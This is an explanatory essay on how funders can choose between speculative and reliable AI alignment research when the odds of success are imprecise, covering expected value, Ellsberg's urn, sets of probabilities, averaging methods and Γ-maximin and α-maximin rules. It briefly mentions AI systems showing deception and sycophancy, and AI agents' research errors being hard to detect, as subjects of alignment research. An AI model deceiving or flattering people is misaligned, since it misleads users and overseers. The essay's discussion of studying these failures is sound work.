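# Funding speculative alignment research when its odds of success are imprecise

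## The funder's choice and what imprecise odds do to it

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Much of it has a fair chance of producing something modest, such as a better test for deceptive behaviour. Speculative agendas are research programmes with a low and disputed chance of a large benefit. For example, a group might propose to develop a mathematical theory of goal-directed agents, hoping that engineers will one day use it to prove claims about how a very capable system will behave. Informed people might put the chance of success anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent.

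The foundations, companies and government agencies that pay for alignment research have to choose between speculative agendas and other uses of the money. The standard method multiplies payoffs by probabilities, and it may not settle the choice when nobody can justify one probability over nearby values. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases. Before considering them, it helps to see where the standard method fails, because it fails less often than a hundredfold disagreement about the odds would suggest.

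### Expected value

The standard method is to choose the option with the highest expected value. To find it, one lists the ways things could turn out, multiplies the value of the option in each case by the probability of that case, and adds up the products. For an option $f$ and a probability function $p$,

$$E_p(f) = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, f(\omega),$$

where $\omega$ runs over the possible states of the world. A grant that yields 100 units of value if the research succeeds, and nothing if it fails, has an expected value of 5 when the chance of success is 5 percent. No such grant ever yields 5. The figure weighs success by how likely it is, and for a funder who makes a great many independent grants of the same kind it comes close to the average return on each.

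A funder who follows this method gives no extra credit for certainty and values a guaranteed 5 units the same as a one-in-twenty chance of 100. Many people would take the guarantee, but their disagreement is about how to treat known odds. With a speculative agenda, the problem comes earlier, because the funder has no probability to put into the formula. The 100-unit grant is worth 10 units if its chance of success is 10 percent, but only a tenth of a unit if the chance is 0.1 percent.

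### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urn

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where we cannot form such a group, usually because "the situation dealt with is in a high degree unique". New theories of agency involve uncertainty in this sense, since nobody has a table of outcomes for them like the ones insurers have for house fires.

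Knight nevertheless held that in an isolated decision the difference doesn't affect how people act, because they estimate the odds and then treat the estimate like any other probability. Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, described a case that is hard to reconcile with this view. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he asked readers to imagine an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four bets on its colour.

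| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People most often told Ellsberg that they preferred bet I to II and bet IV to III. Suppose that someone with these preferences is maximising expected value with probabilities $r$, $b$ and $y$ for red, black and yellow. Preferring I to II requires $r > b$. Preferring IV to III requires $b + y > r + y$, and subtracting $y$ from both sides leaves $b > r$. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. Pessimism about the number of black balls doesn't explain the preferences either, because it would make bet III, which pays unless the ball is black, more attractive than IV.

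The chance of winning is known for bets I and IV: one third for I and two thirds for IV. The chance of winning bet II could be anything from zero to two thirds, and that of winning bet III anything from one third to one. Ellsberg called this uncertainty about the probabilities ambiguity, as opposed to risk, where the probabilities are known. Ambiguity aversion is the tendency to value an option less because its probabilities are uncertain. It differs from disliking risk, since bet I is also risky and loses two times in three.

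Not everyone answers this way. Some of the colleagues Ellsberg questioned, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the standard theory. Others saw that their choices conflicted with the theory and stood by them after reflection, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms the choices break. Ellsberg's account of ambiguity fairly describes a speculative agenda. He expected ambiguity to be common in the results of research and development, and observed that it can be high even where information is plentiful, if experts disagree.

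People's aversion to ambiguity in the urn case may not extend to long shots. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018), in *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, tested attitudes over several ranges of likelihood and found the usual aversion for gains of moderate likelihood. When they lowered the likelihoods or introduced losses, they mostly found neutrality or even a preference for ambiguity. Besides, what people prefer does not determine what a funder should prefer. The urn matters here only because it is a simple case of orderly, considered preferences that no single probability function can reproduce.

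### A set of probabilities in place of one

The usual remedy is to replace the single function with a set of probabilities, which contains every probability function that the funder's evidence leaves open. Philosophers also call this set a credal set or a representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion about everything, the members disagree, and the committee as a whole represents the funder's state of belief.

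In Ellsberg's urn, every probability function in the set gives red a probability of $1/3$, black some probability $\lambda$ between 0 and $2/3$, and yellow the remaining $2/3 - \lambda$. An option's expected-value range is the range of expected values it has across the set. Bet I is worth $33.33 on every function and bet IV $66.67, while bet II ranges from $0 to $66.67 and bet III from $33.33 to $100. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III is preferring, each time, the option whose range is a single value.

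The set holds more information than a list of ranges would. Black and yellow each have a probability somewhere between 0 and $2/3$, but "black or yellow" has a probability of exactly $2/3$ on every function, because a committee member who thinks black more likely must think yellow less likely by the same amount. Someone who wrote down only the two ranges would lose this fact, which explains why bet IV is free of ambiguity.

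Sets also show a difference that a single number hides. Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while another has never been tossed and may be biased to any degree. A single probability function would probably give heads a probability of one half for both coins. With sets, the tested coin gets only one half and the untested coin gets every value from 0 to 1, which is closer to what the evidence warrants. But the probabilities in a set have no weights. A funder who could say how much more credible 5 percent is than 0.1 percent could average the candidates into one number and use ordinary expected value. Whether funders who can't say this should average them anyway depends on where their range came from.

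When a set of probability functions replaces a single one, there may no longer be one best option. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 28 and 70 percent. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails has the highest expected value if the chance of heads is below 40 percent, the third bet if it is between 40 percent and two thirds, and the bet on heads if it is above two thirds. Each bet is therefore best for some of the permitted probabilities, so a person who first settles on one probability is in effect choosing the bet.

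A funder with imprecise odds can still rank some options. If option A has a higher expected value than option B on every probability function in the set, then A unanimously dominates B. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, an essay on choosing between charities whose long-run effects nobody can foresee, treats it as compelling that one should then prefer A. A funder who accepts expected value in ordinary cases seems to have no grounds for choosing B, since it is worse by every estimate the funder is willing to entertain.

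The test compares the two options one function at a time, so one can dominate the other even when their expected-value ranges overlap almost entirely. Suppose two versions of an agenda would succeed in exactly the same circumstances, with a chance between 0.1 and 10 percent, and that success would be worth 100 for the first and 110 for the second. Their expected values range from 0.1 to 10 and from 0.11 to 11, but the second version dominates because $110p$ is greater than $100p$ for every $p$ in the set.

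### The running example

A funder has one grant of fixed size to give, and two candidates.

- The speculative agenda, S, pays 100 with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. The funder's evidence leaves open every value of $p$ from 0.001 to 0.1.
- The reliable project, R, pays 2 for certain.

The expected value of S is $100p$, so it ranges from 0.1 to 10. S and R are equally good in expectation when $100p = 2$, so the break-even probability is 2 percent. If $p$ is half a percent, S is worth 0.5, a quarter of what R is worth. If $p$ is 5 percent, S is worth 5, two and a half times as much as R. Since the break-even probability lies inside the range for $p$, neither option unanimously dominates the other.

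Payoffs are in units of value, so any diminishing marginal value is already counted and 100 is fifty times as good as 2. Returns are linear in money, so half the grant would buy half the expected value from either project. R is certain so that only S's odds are ambiguous. S can fail but cannot do harm. Real grants are less simple, and later sections relax these assumptions where it matters.

The example is also harder than the urn case. In the urn, the known chance of drawing red, one third, is exactly the midpoint of the range for black, so a person who avoids the ambiguous bet gives up nothing if they judge it by that midpoint. But R's value of 2 is well below the midpoint of S's range, 5.05, so a funder who turns S down to avoid unclear odds may be giving up a good deal of value.

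### What changes as the payoff changes

If the odds stay the same but the payoff of S is $V$, the expected value of S runs from $0.001V$ to $0.1V$, and the break-even probability is $2/V$. If $V$ is below 20, S is worth less than 2 even on the most optimistic function in the set, so R unanimously dominates. If $V$ is above 2,000, S is worth more than 2 even on the most pessimistic function, so S unanimously dominates. If $V$ is between 20 and 2,000, S has the higher expected value on some functions and R on others.

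| Payoff of S if it succeeds | Expected-value range of S | Break-even probability | Against R, worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 to 1 | 20% | R ahead on every function |
| 100 | 0.1 to 10 | 2% | functions divided |
| 1,000 | 1 to 100 | 0.2% | functions divided |
| 5,000 | 5 to 500 | 0.04% | S ahead on every function |

The last row has by far the widest range, almost 500 units from end to end, but it is one of the easy cases because the value of the alternative falls outside that range. Even with estimates a hundredfold apart, the funder can choose without settling the odds if the payoff is below 20 or above 2,000. The choice is open only when the value of the alternative falls inside the range, which can happen even when the range is narrow. If the funder's evidence confined $p$ to between 1.5 and 2.5 percent, S would be worth between 1.5 and 2.5, and the functions would still disagree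 about which option is better. If it confined $p$ to between 3 and 10 percent, a range seven times as wide, S would be ahead on all of them.

The same holds for improvements in the evidence. Raising the low end from 0.1 to 1 percent would cut the disagreement from a hundredfold to tenfold, but the functions would be as divided over S and R as before. Raising it to 2.1 percent would make every function favor S. Changing the alternative can also produce agreement. With its original range of odds, S is worse on every function than a project certain to yield 12, and better on every function than one certain to yield 0.05.

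People who work with imprecise probabilities in other fields sort their conclusions in much the same way. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, asks what studies that might improve a medical decision are worth when the evidence supports a whole set of probability functions. He calculates the range of values and compares it with a decision threshold, which separates the conclusions that hold on every function from those that depend on an arbitrary choice of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and suggests that in most ordinary situations a person with imprecise probabilities will act more or less as a person with precise ones would. Speculative agendas may be an exception, because the high payoffs that make them worth considering, combined with chances that may be tiny, can easily produce a range of values that includes the value of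 the safer project.

With a payoff of 100, the running example is in the contested stretch, at five times its lower edge and a twentieth of its upper one. The funder therefore needs a further rule, and the choice of rule can decide the grant. A funder who looks only at the low end of each range compares 0.1 with 2 and picks R, while one who looks only at the high end compares 10 with 2 and picks S. Iskandar advises fixing the rule before seeing the results. That is sound advice for a funder too, since anyone free to pick the rule afterwards can justify either grant.

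## Where a range of 0.1 to 10 percent comes from, and whether to replace it with one number

The range in the running example comes from the opinions of informed people. A funder has good reason to ask why those opinions differ so much, because some causes of disagreement justify discarding an estimate. The funder can ignore an expert's number if that expert misread the proposal. But if two experts read it with equal care and expect different things of future AI systems, the funder has to keep both numbers or find a way to combine them.

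### Why informed people disagree

People often estimate a project's odds from the record of similar projects, which forecasters call its reference class. A mathematical theory of goal-directed agents could reasonably be placed in several classes, which give different success rates. One forecaster might count attempts to put a loosely understood subject on a mathematical footing, such as those that produced probability theory and the theory of computation. Another might count mathematical theories that later let engineers guarantee the behaviour of a complicated machine, of which there are fewer. A third might count alignment agendas, most of which are too young to have clearly succeeded or failed.

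A longer record might not help much, because success in alignment research is hard to recognise. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for a good answer and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely test a powerful system by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how much the results mean for the system they care about. Physicists also made bad judgements of this kind, and for much of the nineteenth century believed in an aether that carried light waves, but experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them. In alignment, a mistake may not be exposed until a dangerous system is released.

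Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about research by AI agents, whose mistakes they expect to be harder to spot than human ones, but they think human research contains undetected errors too. They also list choosing between research directions, which is the funder's job, as a task that is hard to supervise.

If success is hard to recognise, experts may also give odds on different outcomes. Suppose two experts agree that a group has a 10 percent chance of producing a theory that the field accepts. The first counts that as success and answers 10 percent. The second counts it as success only if the theory would also hold up when applied to a very capable system. She thinks one accepted theory in a hundred would, so she answers 0.1 percent. A funder who asked them both to define success would learn that they agree on the odds of an accepted theory but disagree about whether acceptance is enough.

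### How well researchers judge safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experienced researchers agree about proposals. The study aimed to test whether AI models can pick the better of two safety proposals, so it needed to establish which one experienced people would pick. It began with 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, worked out questions that might have motivated them, then wrote 135 new proposals from 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

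Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 49 percent across all revised judgements. It reached 68 percent only where the researcher then reported strong confidence, which happened in fewer than a fifth of those judgements.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77 percent of the judgements on the remaining 92 pairs. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent, and nearly all the others were within the margin of error of chance. Funders have to decide about whatever proposals arrive, so the lower figures are a better guide for them than the 77 percent, which comes from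 pairs selected for clear preferences.

Some of the disagreement was due to haste. The researchers had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. Baig and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement using transcripts of the discussions. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6 percent both had found the text confusing, and in 9 percent one had not known about relevant earlier work. A funder can fix these problems with more time and better reviewers. In another 23 percent the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings, and in 21 percent they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently.

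Only the disagreement about facts clearly belongs in a range for $p$. Disagreement about importance concerns the payoff of S, and the funder should record it there. If reviewers give one overall score, that score combines these disagreements and can make the odds look more disputed than they are.

Reviewers would probably disagree more about speculative agendas than this study found, because its proposals were for short empirical projects and the researchers compared their quality without having to estimate a chance of success. No one carried out the projects, so the figures measure how much the researchers agreed, not how accurate they were. The study included ten researchers from two institutions, so the exact percentages may not apply to other reviewers. Still, if specialists can barely agree on which of two modest experiments is better, a hundredfold spread in estimates of a new theory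 of agency's chance of success is not surprising.

Averaging reviewers' scores hides such disagreement. Suppose four reviewers each give one proposal a 3, while another proposal gets two 5s and two 1s. A panel that ranks proposals by average score treats them alike, although the second looks much more like a speculative agenda. ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, gives its programme directors discretion to fund a proposal that some reviewers scored badly. Neither practice establishes a proposal's odds of success, because averaging gives every reviewer the same weight whatever the reason for the disagreement, and discretion lets one person decide how to weigh the reviews.

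### What AI mathematics changes

Progress in AI has weakened one reason for pessimism about mathematical agendas. OpenAI reports in its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and has already helped solve long-standing open problems. Another OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. A funder who gave S a low estimate because they expected the mathematics to take people fifty years should revise that estimate.

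How far the range moves depends on which part of the estimate people disagree about. Let $m$ be the chance that someone solves the mathematics, and $a$ the chance that a solution, once found, brings the hoped-for benefit in real systems, so that $p = m \times a$. Suppose an optimist puts $m$ at 50 percent and $a$ at 20 percent, which gives 10 percent, while a pessimist puts $m$ at 5 percent and $a$ at 2 percent, which gives 0.1 percent. If both come to believe that AI raises $m$ to 90 percent, the optimist's estimate becomes 18 percent and the pessimist's 1.8 percent. Their estimates then differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100, and the lower one is just below the break-even probability of 2 percent.

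Suppose instead that before the advance both had put $m$ at 50 percent, while the optimist put $a$ at 20 percent and the pessimist put it at 0.2 percent. The same advance raises their estimates to 18 percent and 0.18 percent. These are still a hundredfold apart, because the two people already agreed about the mathematics and disagreed only about $a$.

The second case is probably closer to the truth for many agendas. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but it cannot establish that the theorem's assumptions describe the system a company is about to release. Bowkis and colleagues class proving a mathematical result as a "crisp" task, meaning one where experts reliably agree on the right answer. For the remaining "fuzzy" tasks, they single out the difficulty of judging what indirect measurements mean for a system's alignment and of combining many pieces of evidence that may share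 the same mistaken assumption.

AI can also do well on alignment work when there is a good measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated researchers devise training methods against ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures. This is encouraging for projects that have a benchmark, but those tend to resemble R more than S.

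If AI systems will soon solve the mathematics for anyone who asks, the agenda is more likely to succeed, but a grant for the mathematics adds little. The money might do more if it funded the work that connects the theorem to real systems.

### The case for keeping the range

After the funder has discarded the misreadings, defined success and accounted for disputes about importance in the payoff, careful people may still give estimates from 0.1 to 10 percent. Does the funder's own belief have to be a single number?

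According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that one person can be in conflict in the same way as a group, and that a set of probabilities represents that person's state of belief better than any single probability function. James Joyce, another philosopher who defends sets of probabilities, treats one person's set as a committee. He argues that no member has strong enough grounds to claim that the others are wrong, so the person should not take sides either.

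Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, develops this idea for choices whose consequences are hard to foresee, and explains when ignorance justifies using a set of probability functions and when it does not. Moving your hand to the left might set off a chain of events that ends in a hurricane, but so might keeping it still. These possibilities are symmetrical, so it is reasonable to give them equal probability, and they cancel out. Saving children from malaria affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The opposing arguments have nothing in common, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Greaves explores the view that when evidence does not favour one probability function over others, a rational person must remain neutral between them and keep them all.

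Speculative agendas usually resemble the malaria case. Reasons for optimism about a theory of agency might include the past usefulness of abstract mathematics and the group's talent. Reasons for pessimism might include the gap between idealised agents and trained neural networks. These reasons are not symmetric, so we can't use symmetry to choose a single probability.

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) defends sets of probabilities because they avoid arbitrary choices, and describes a test that separates real indecision from a tie. Suppose a funder thinks S and R are exactly equal because $p$ is exactly 2 percent. If the payoff of S rises from 100 to 105, the funder should then prefer S, which would be worth 2.1. But a funder who finds it unclear whether $p$ is nearer 0.1 or 10 percent would be no more decided than before. A set can represent this indecision, because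 the expected value of S now runs from 0.105 to 10.5, so S is still better than R on some probabilities in the set and worse on others. With a single probability, any two options are either unequal or tied, and a small bonus always breaks a tie.

The funder could try to get one number by weighting the functions in the set and averaging them, since most people who hold a range of 0.1 to 10 percent find some parts of it more plausible than others. DiGiovanni replies that the reasons which made the first judgement indeterminate usually make the weights indeterminate too. Someone who cannot decide how much the gap between theory and neural networks matters will not find it easier to decide how plausible each opinion about that gap is. The number a funder would give if forced to choose one may be the best single number and still be no better than a range.

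Evidence that leaves several chances open does not by itself justify using a set of probabilities. Suppose a box contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 10 percent of the time and one that lands heads 90 percent of the time. You draw a coin at random and toss it. The chance of heads is either 10 or 90 percent, and you don't know which, but you should give heads a probability of exactly one half because you know you were equally likely to draw each kind. Joyce, who defends sets, also rejects the principle that your probabilities should cover every chance your evidence does not exclude.

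For a mathematical agenda the principle would have absurd results. If success depended entirely on whether a certain conjecture is true, its chance would be either 0 or 100 percent, because the conjecture is already true or false. Every such agenda would then get a range from 0 to 100 percent, however strong the evidence for the conjecture. A wide range therefore justifies using a set only if the funder also lacks a good way to weight the values within it. If the funder had evidence that speculative agendas came in two equally common kinds, with chances of 0.1 and 10 percent, and couldn't tell which kind S was, it should use the average, 5.05 percent.

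### The case for one number

Defenders of a single number can accept most of this description of the evidence and still deny that it calls for a set of probabilities. Greaves describes their position and allows that it may be correct. They hold that rationality requires definite probabilities, so each person settles on some by whatever means are available and chooses the option with the highest expected value. On this view, people can differ without anyone being irrational, and the discomfort of choosing has no rational basis.

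One argument for this view is that the funder has to choose anyway. Someone who funds S over R acts as if $p$ were above 2 percent, so it seems more honest to admit the estimate and examine it. DiGiovanni answers that the choice may rest on something other than an estimate of total consequences, such as a duty towards particular people. That is a good answer for a private donor with several kinds of obligation, but it helps less in the running example, where the payoffs of 100 and 2 are supposed to include everything the funder values.

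The record of forecasters gives a stronger argument for using one number. People who put exact probabilities on political events do better than chance, and the best do much better, although those events are also unprecedented in many ways and involve possibilities that nobody has listed. Exact numbers might therefore also be useful for research agendas. DiGiovanni accepts that such forecasts contain information but doubts how far the success carries over to the distant future, and adds that nobody has shown that forecasters benefit from ever more decimal places. The grant for S falls somewhere between political forecasting and predicting the distant future. Its results would come sooner than the effects that concern DiGiovanni, but few forecasters have a record on events this rare. A forecaster who is reliable to the nearest percentage point can tell 10 percent from 2 percent, but not 1.5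 percent from 2 percent.

Defenders of single numbers also point out that people may have good reasons they can't state. Mathematicians are often right about whether a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. An experienced grant-maker's hunch that S has about a 3 percent chance might also reflect real knowledge, even if the grant-maker can't say why it isn't 1 percent. But proofs or counterexamples eventually test a mathematician's hunches, while someone who funds agendas with a few percent chance of success over decades gets very little correction. DiGiovanni also notes that intuition can do worse than chance, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found with undergraduates.

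A more practical suggestion is to keep one number and note how easily it would change. The funder might write down 2 percent and add that there is an even chance that a week's study would at least double or halve it. This distinguishes firm estimates from flimsy ones, which is part of what sets were meant to do. DiGiovanni thinks it still leaves out suspension of judgement, because the funder always has a definite opinion. The note doesn't affect a decision about a grant that must go out today, because expected value uses only the 2 percent, but it matters when the funder can wait and learn more first.

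Sets also have a problem, because the ends of the range look as arbitrary as any single number. It is hard to say, for example, why the lower end should be 0.1 percent and not 0.08. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends are vague but holds that an arbitrary boundary is still better than an arbitrary point. Moving either end modestly would leave the functions as divided over S and R as before. But this defence works only for a rule that depends on whether the functions agree. If a rule scores S by one end of its range, the result depends directly on a boundary that nobody can defend exactly.

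If you use ranges, new evidence can also make a precise probability imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White in which this happens. You know nothing about a certain statement, so your probability for it is the whole range from 0 to 1. Someone writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, making sure that the true one is on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability for heads is one half. The coin then lands with the statement facing up. It has landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so your probability for heads must now also range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had landed up, so you knew before the toss that looking at the coin would replace your precise probability with the full range.

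Topey (2012), in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that Joyce's account of sets leads to inconsistent beliefs here, if you also accept that your present beliefs should match those you expect to have later. Defenders of sets would have to give up that principle or concede that the right probability in this case is precise. They can reply that every function in the set obeys the principle, and that seeing the statement leaves you with a different set than seeing its negation would, even though both sets give heads the same range. The reply seems logically adequate to me, but it does not make the result comfortable for someone who hoped to learn something.

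Adam Elga objects that people who hold a range of probabilities can end up turning down a certain gain. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, and someone offers you two bets in turn. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Anyone who takes both gains 5 for certain. With a single probability $h$ for heads, the bets are worth $15 - 25h$ and $25h - 10$, which add up to 5, so at least one must have a positive value. Someone with a full range from 0 to 1 finds each bet worth anywhere from −10 to 15, and many decision rules would let that person refuse both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some rules for sets of probabilities forbid this, as Elga later acknowledged, and that other philosophers see nothing wrong with permitting it. So the objection counts against particular decision rules, and leaves open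 whether a set is the right description of a person's beliefs.

### Averaging the range

An obvious way for the funder to get one number from the range is to treat every value of $p$ between 0.1 and 10 percent as equally likely. The average is then the midpoint, 5.05 percent, and S beats R easily.

But people who disagree by a factor of a hundred are arguably disagreeing about orders of magnitude. On that view the stretch from 0.1 to 1 percent deserves the same weight as the stretch from 1 to 10 percent. This is the log-uniform distribution, and its mean is

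$$\frac{0.1 - 0.001}{\ln(0.1/0.001)} = \frac{0.099}{4.605} \approx 0.0215,$$

or 2.15 percent. S wins by a small margin. The funder might instead take the geometric mean of the ends, $\sqrt{0.001 \times 0.1} = 0.01$, which is 1 percent, and fund R. Or the funder might ask how many agendas like S one would have to support for each success. The answer lies between 10 and 1,000, and if every number in that range is equally likely, the average chance of success is only 0.47 percent.

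| How the funder averages | Chance of success | Expected value of S | Grant goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight to each value of $p$ | 5.05% | 5.05 | S |
| Equal weight to each order of magnitude | 2.15% | 2.15 | S, narrowly |
| Geometric mean of the two ends | 1% | 1 | R |
| Equal weight to each number of agendas per success | 0.47% | 0.47 | R |

A well-known philosophical example of this problem is Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, which DiGiovanni also uses. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and you know nothing else about them. If all side lengths are equally likely, a cube has a 50 percent chance of having sides shorter than half a metre. If all face areas are equally likely, the chance is only 25 percent. Giving equal weight to possibilities you cannot tell apart therefore yields no answer until you choose how to describe them.

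The narrow verdict for S is also sensitive to the low end of the range. If it were 0.05 percent instead of 0.1, the log-uniform mean would fall to 1.88 percent and the grant would go to R. It would be strange for the choice to depend on whether the most pessimistic adviser had said one in a thousand or one in two thousand.

This does not by itself show that any single number is arbitrary, because the four methods are not equally good. The geometric mean, 1 percent, is a poor choice for a funder who believes the log-uniform distribution, because it is the median of that distribution and expected value depends on the mean. It makes more sense for a funder with just two trusted experts, one at each end of the range, since averaging the logarithms of their odds also gives roughly 1 percent.

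The funder can compare what the other methods imply with the evidence. Equal weight on each value of $p$ implies an 81 percent probability that the chance of success is above the break-even point of 2 percent. That probability is 35 percent with equal weight on orders of magnitude, and 4 percent with equal weight on the number of agendas per success. Many people who have read the proposal would reject 81 percent as too high and 4 percent as too low. If so, they have evidence beyond the range itself, and they should use it.

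The calculation shows that a formula cannot replace judgement. Defenders of precise probabilities can accept this, since they claimed only that a judgement is needed. Their position becomes hard to defend when the funder has rejected every weighting that misdescribes the evidence and the remaining ones still give probabilities on both sides of break-even. The choice of weighting then determines whether the funder makes the grant. Such a split seems likely in the running example, because even the moderate log-uniform estimate is within a fifth of a percentage point of the break-even probability.

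With some other payoffs, the same uncertainty about weights would not change the decision. If success were worth 1,000, the break-even probability would be 0.2 percent, and a funder using any of the four methods would fund S. If it were worth 30, the break-even probability would be 6.7 percent, and the funder would choose R under all four. The methods lead to different choices only when the payoff is between about 40 and 430, whereas the full range of probabilities leaves the choice open for payoffs from 20 to 2,000. A funder who trusts these four methods to cover the reasonable weightings can therefore decide many cases that the range alone leaves open, but not the case of S, because its payoff of 100 is one for which the methods disagree.

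## Rules that weigh the worst case: Γ-maximin and its softer relatives

A funder who won't average the range can score each option by the lowest expected value it has anywhere in the set. Γ-maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The Γ is a statistician's symbol for the set of probabilities. If we write that set as $\mathcal{P}$, the score of an option $f$ is

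$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} E_p(f).$$

The worst case here is the lowest expected value across the set of probability functions, not the worst outcome. The worst outcome of S is 0, as it is for any project that can fail. But the most pessimistic function in the set assigns S a one-in-a-thousand chance of yielding 100, so S scores 0.1. R scores 2, so the funder chooses R.

Γ-maximin favors R by a wide margin. R is worth 2 on every function, so the lowest expected value of S can exceed 2 only if all its expected values do. A funder who follows Γ-maximin therefore never chooses a speculative agenda over a certain alternative unless the agenda has the higher expected value on every function.

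### The axioms behind the rule

The standard defence of Γ-maximin comes from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), who worked out in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* what preferences a person must have to be following the rule. Several of their axioms also belong to standard expected utility theory: the person can rank any two options, the rankings are transitive and don't jump when payoffs change slightly, and an option that does at least as well as another in every state is ranked at least as high.

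Gilboa and Schmeidler depart from the standard theory by weakening its independence axiom. The usual axiom requires anyone who prefers $f$ to $g$ to also prefer a mixture of $f$ and $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ and $h$, whatever $h$ is. A mixture combines the payoffs of two options in fixed proportions. Their weaker axiom, certainty-independence, requires this only when $h$ is constant, meaning that it is worth the same in every state.

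Ellsberg's urn shows what the change allows. Bet I pays $100 on red. Mixed half and half with a bet that pays $100 on yellow, it pays $50 on red or yellow, which is half of bet III. Mixing bet II with the same yellow bet gives half of bet IV. Most of Ellsberg's respondents preferred I to II but IV to III, so mixing in the yellow bet reversed their ranking. The usual axiom rules out this reversal, but certainty-independence allows it because the yellow bet's payoff is not constant. The yellow bet cancels the ambiguity of a bet on black and adds ambiguity to a bet on red.

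The remaining axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that someone who is indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. A bet of $100 on black could have an expected value of zero, and so could a bet of $100 on yellow, but a half-and-half mixture of the two has an expected value of $33.33 on every probability function.

People whose preferences satisfy all these axioms rank options by their lowest expected value over some set of probability functions. Unless they are indifferent between everything, only one (convex) set fits their preferences. But the axioms don't require this set to match the set their evidence leaves open. A funder whose evidence allows anything from 0.1 to 10 percent could satisfy every axiom while acting on a narrower set, say 3 to 8 percent, and would then score S at 3 and fund it.

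The theorem also gives a funder no independent reason to mind ambiguity, because uncertainty aversion is one of its premises. It does show that someone can mind ambiguity and still choose consistently, which answers the charge that Ellsberg's respondents were merely confused.

### Giving the best case some weight

A less severe rule, α-maximin, also counts the highest expected value. The funder picks a number α between 0 and 1 and scores each option by

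$$\alpha \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} E_p(f) + (1-\alpha)\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} E_p(f).$$

When α is 0, this rule is Γ-maximin. When α is one half, the score is the midpoint of the range, and a funder with α below one half counts as ambiguity averse. The score for S is $10\alpha + 0.1(1-\alpha) = 0.1 + 9.9\alpha$, which exceeds 2 when α is above about 0.192. A funder with an α of 0.25 values S at about 2.6 and funds it.

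The same funder has the preferences that Ellsberg observed. With an α of 0.25, bet II is worth $16.67 against $33.33 for bet I, and bet III is worth $50 against $66.67 for bet IV. So a dislike of ambiguity strong enough to explain Ellsberg's preferences may be too weak to justify rejecting S. Even a slight dislike is enough in the urn case, because each unambiguous bet is worth the midpoint of the ambiguous bet's range, but rejecting S takes a stronger one because R is worth well below the midpoint of S's range.

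Even a little weight on the best case greatly lowers the payoff S needs. With α at 0, the funder will back S only if its payoff exceeds 2,000. That threshold falls to about 183 with α at 0.1 and about 78 with α at 0.25.

Γ-maximin leaves the decision to the most pessimistic adviser, but α-maximin gives far more influence to the most optimistic one. If the low end of the range fell from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, the α needed to fund S would rise only from 0.192 to 0.199. If the high end fell from 10 to 5 percent, it would roughly double to 0.39. In research funding, the most optimistic adviser may well be the applicant, so a funder using α-maximin should take at least as much care over who sets the top of the range as over who sets the bottom.

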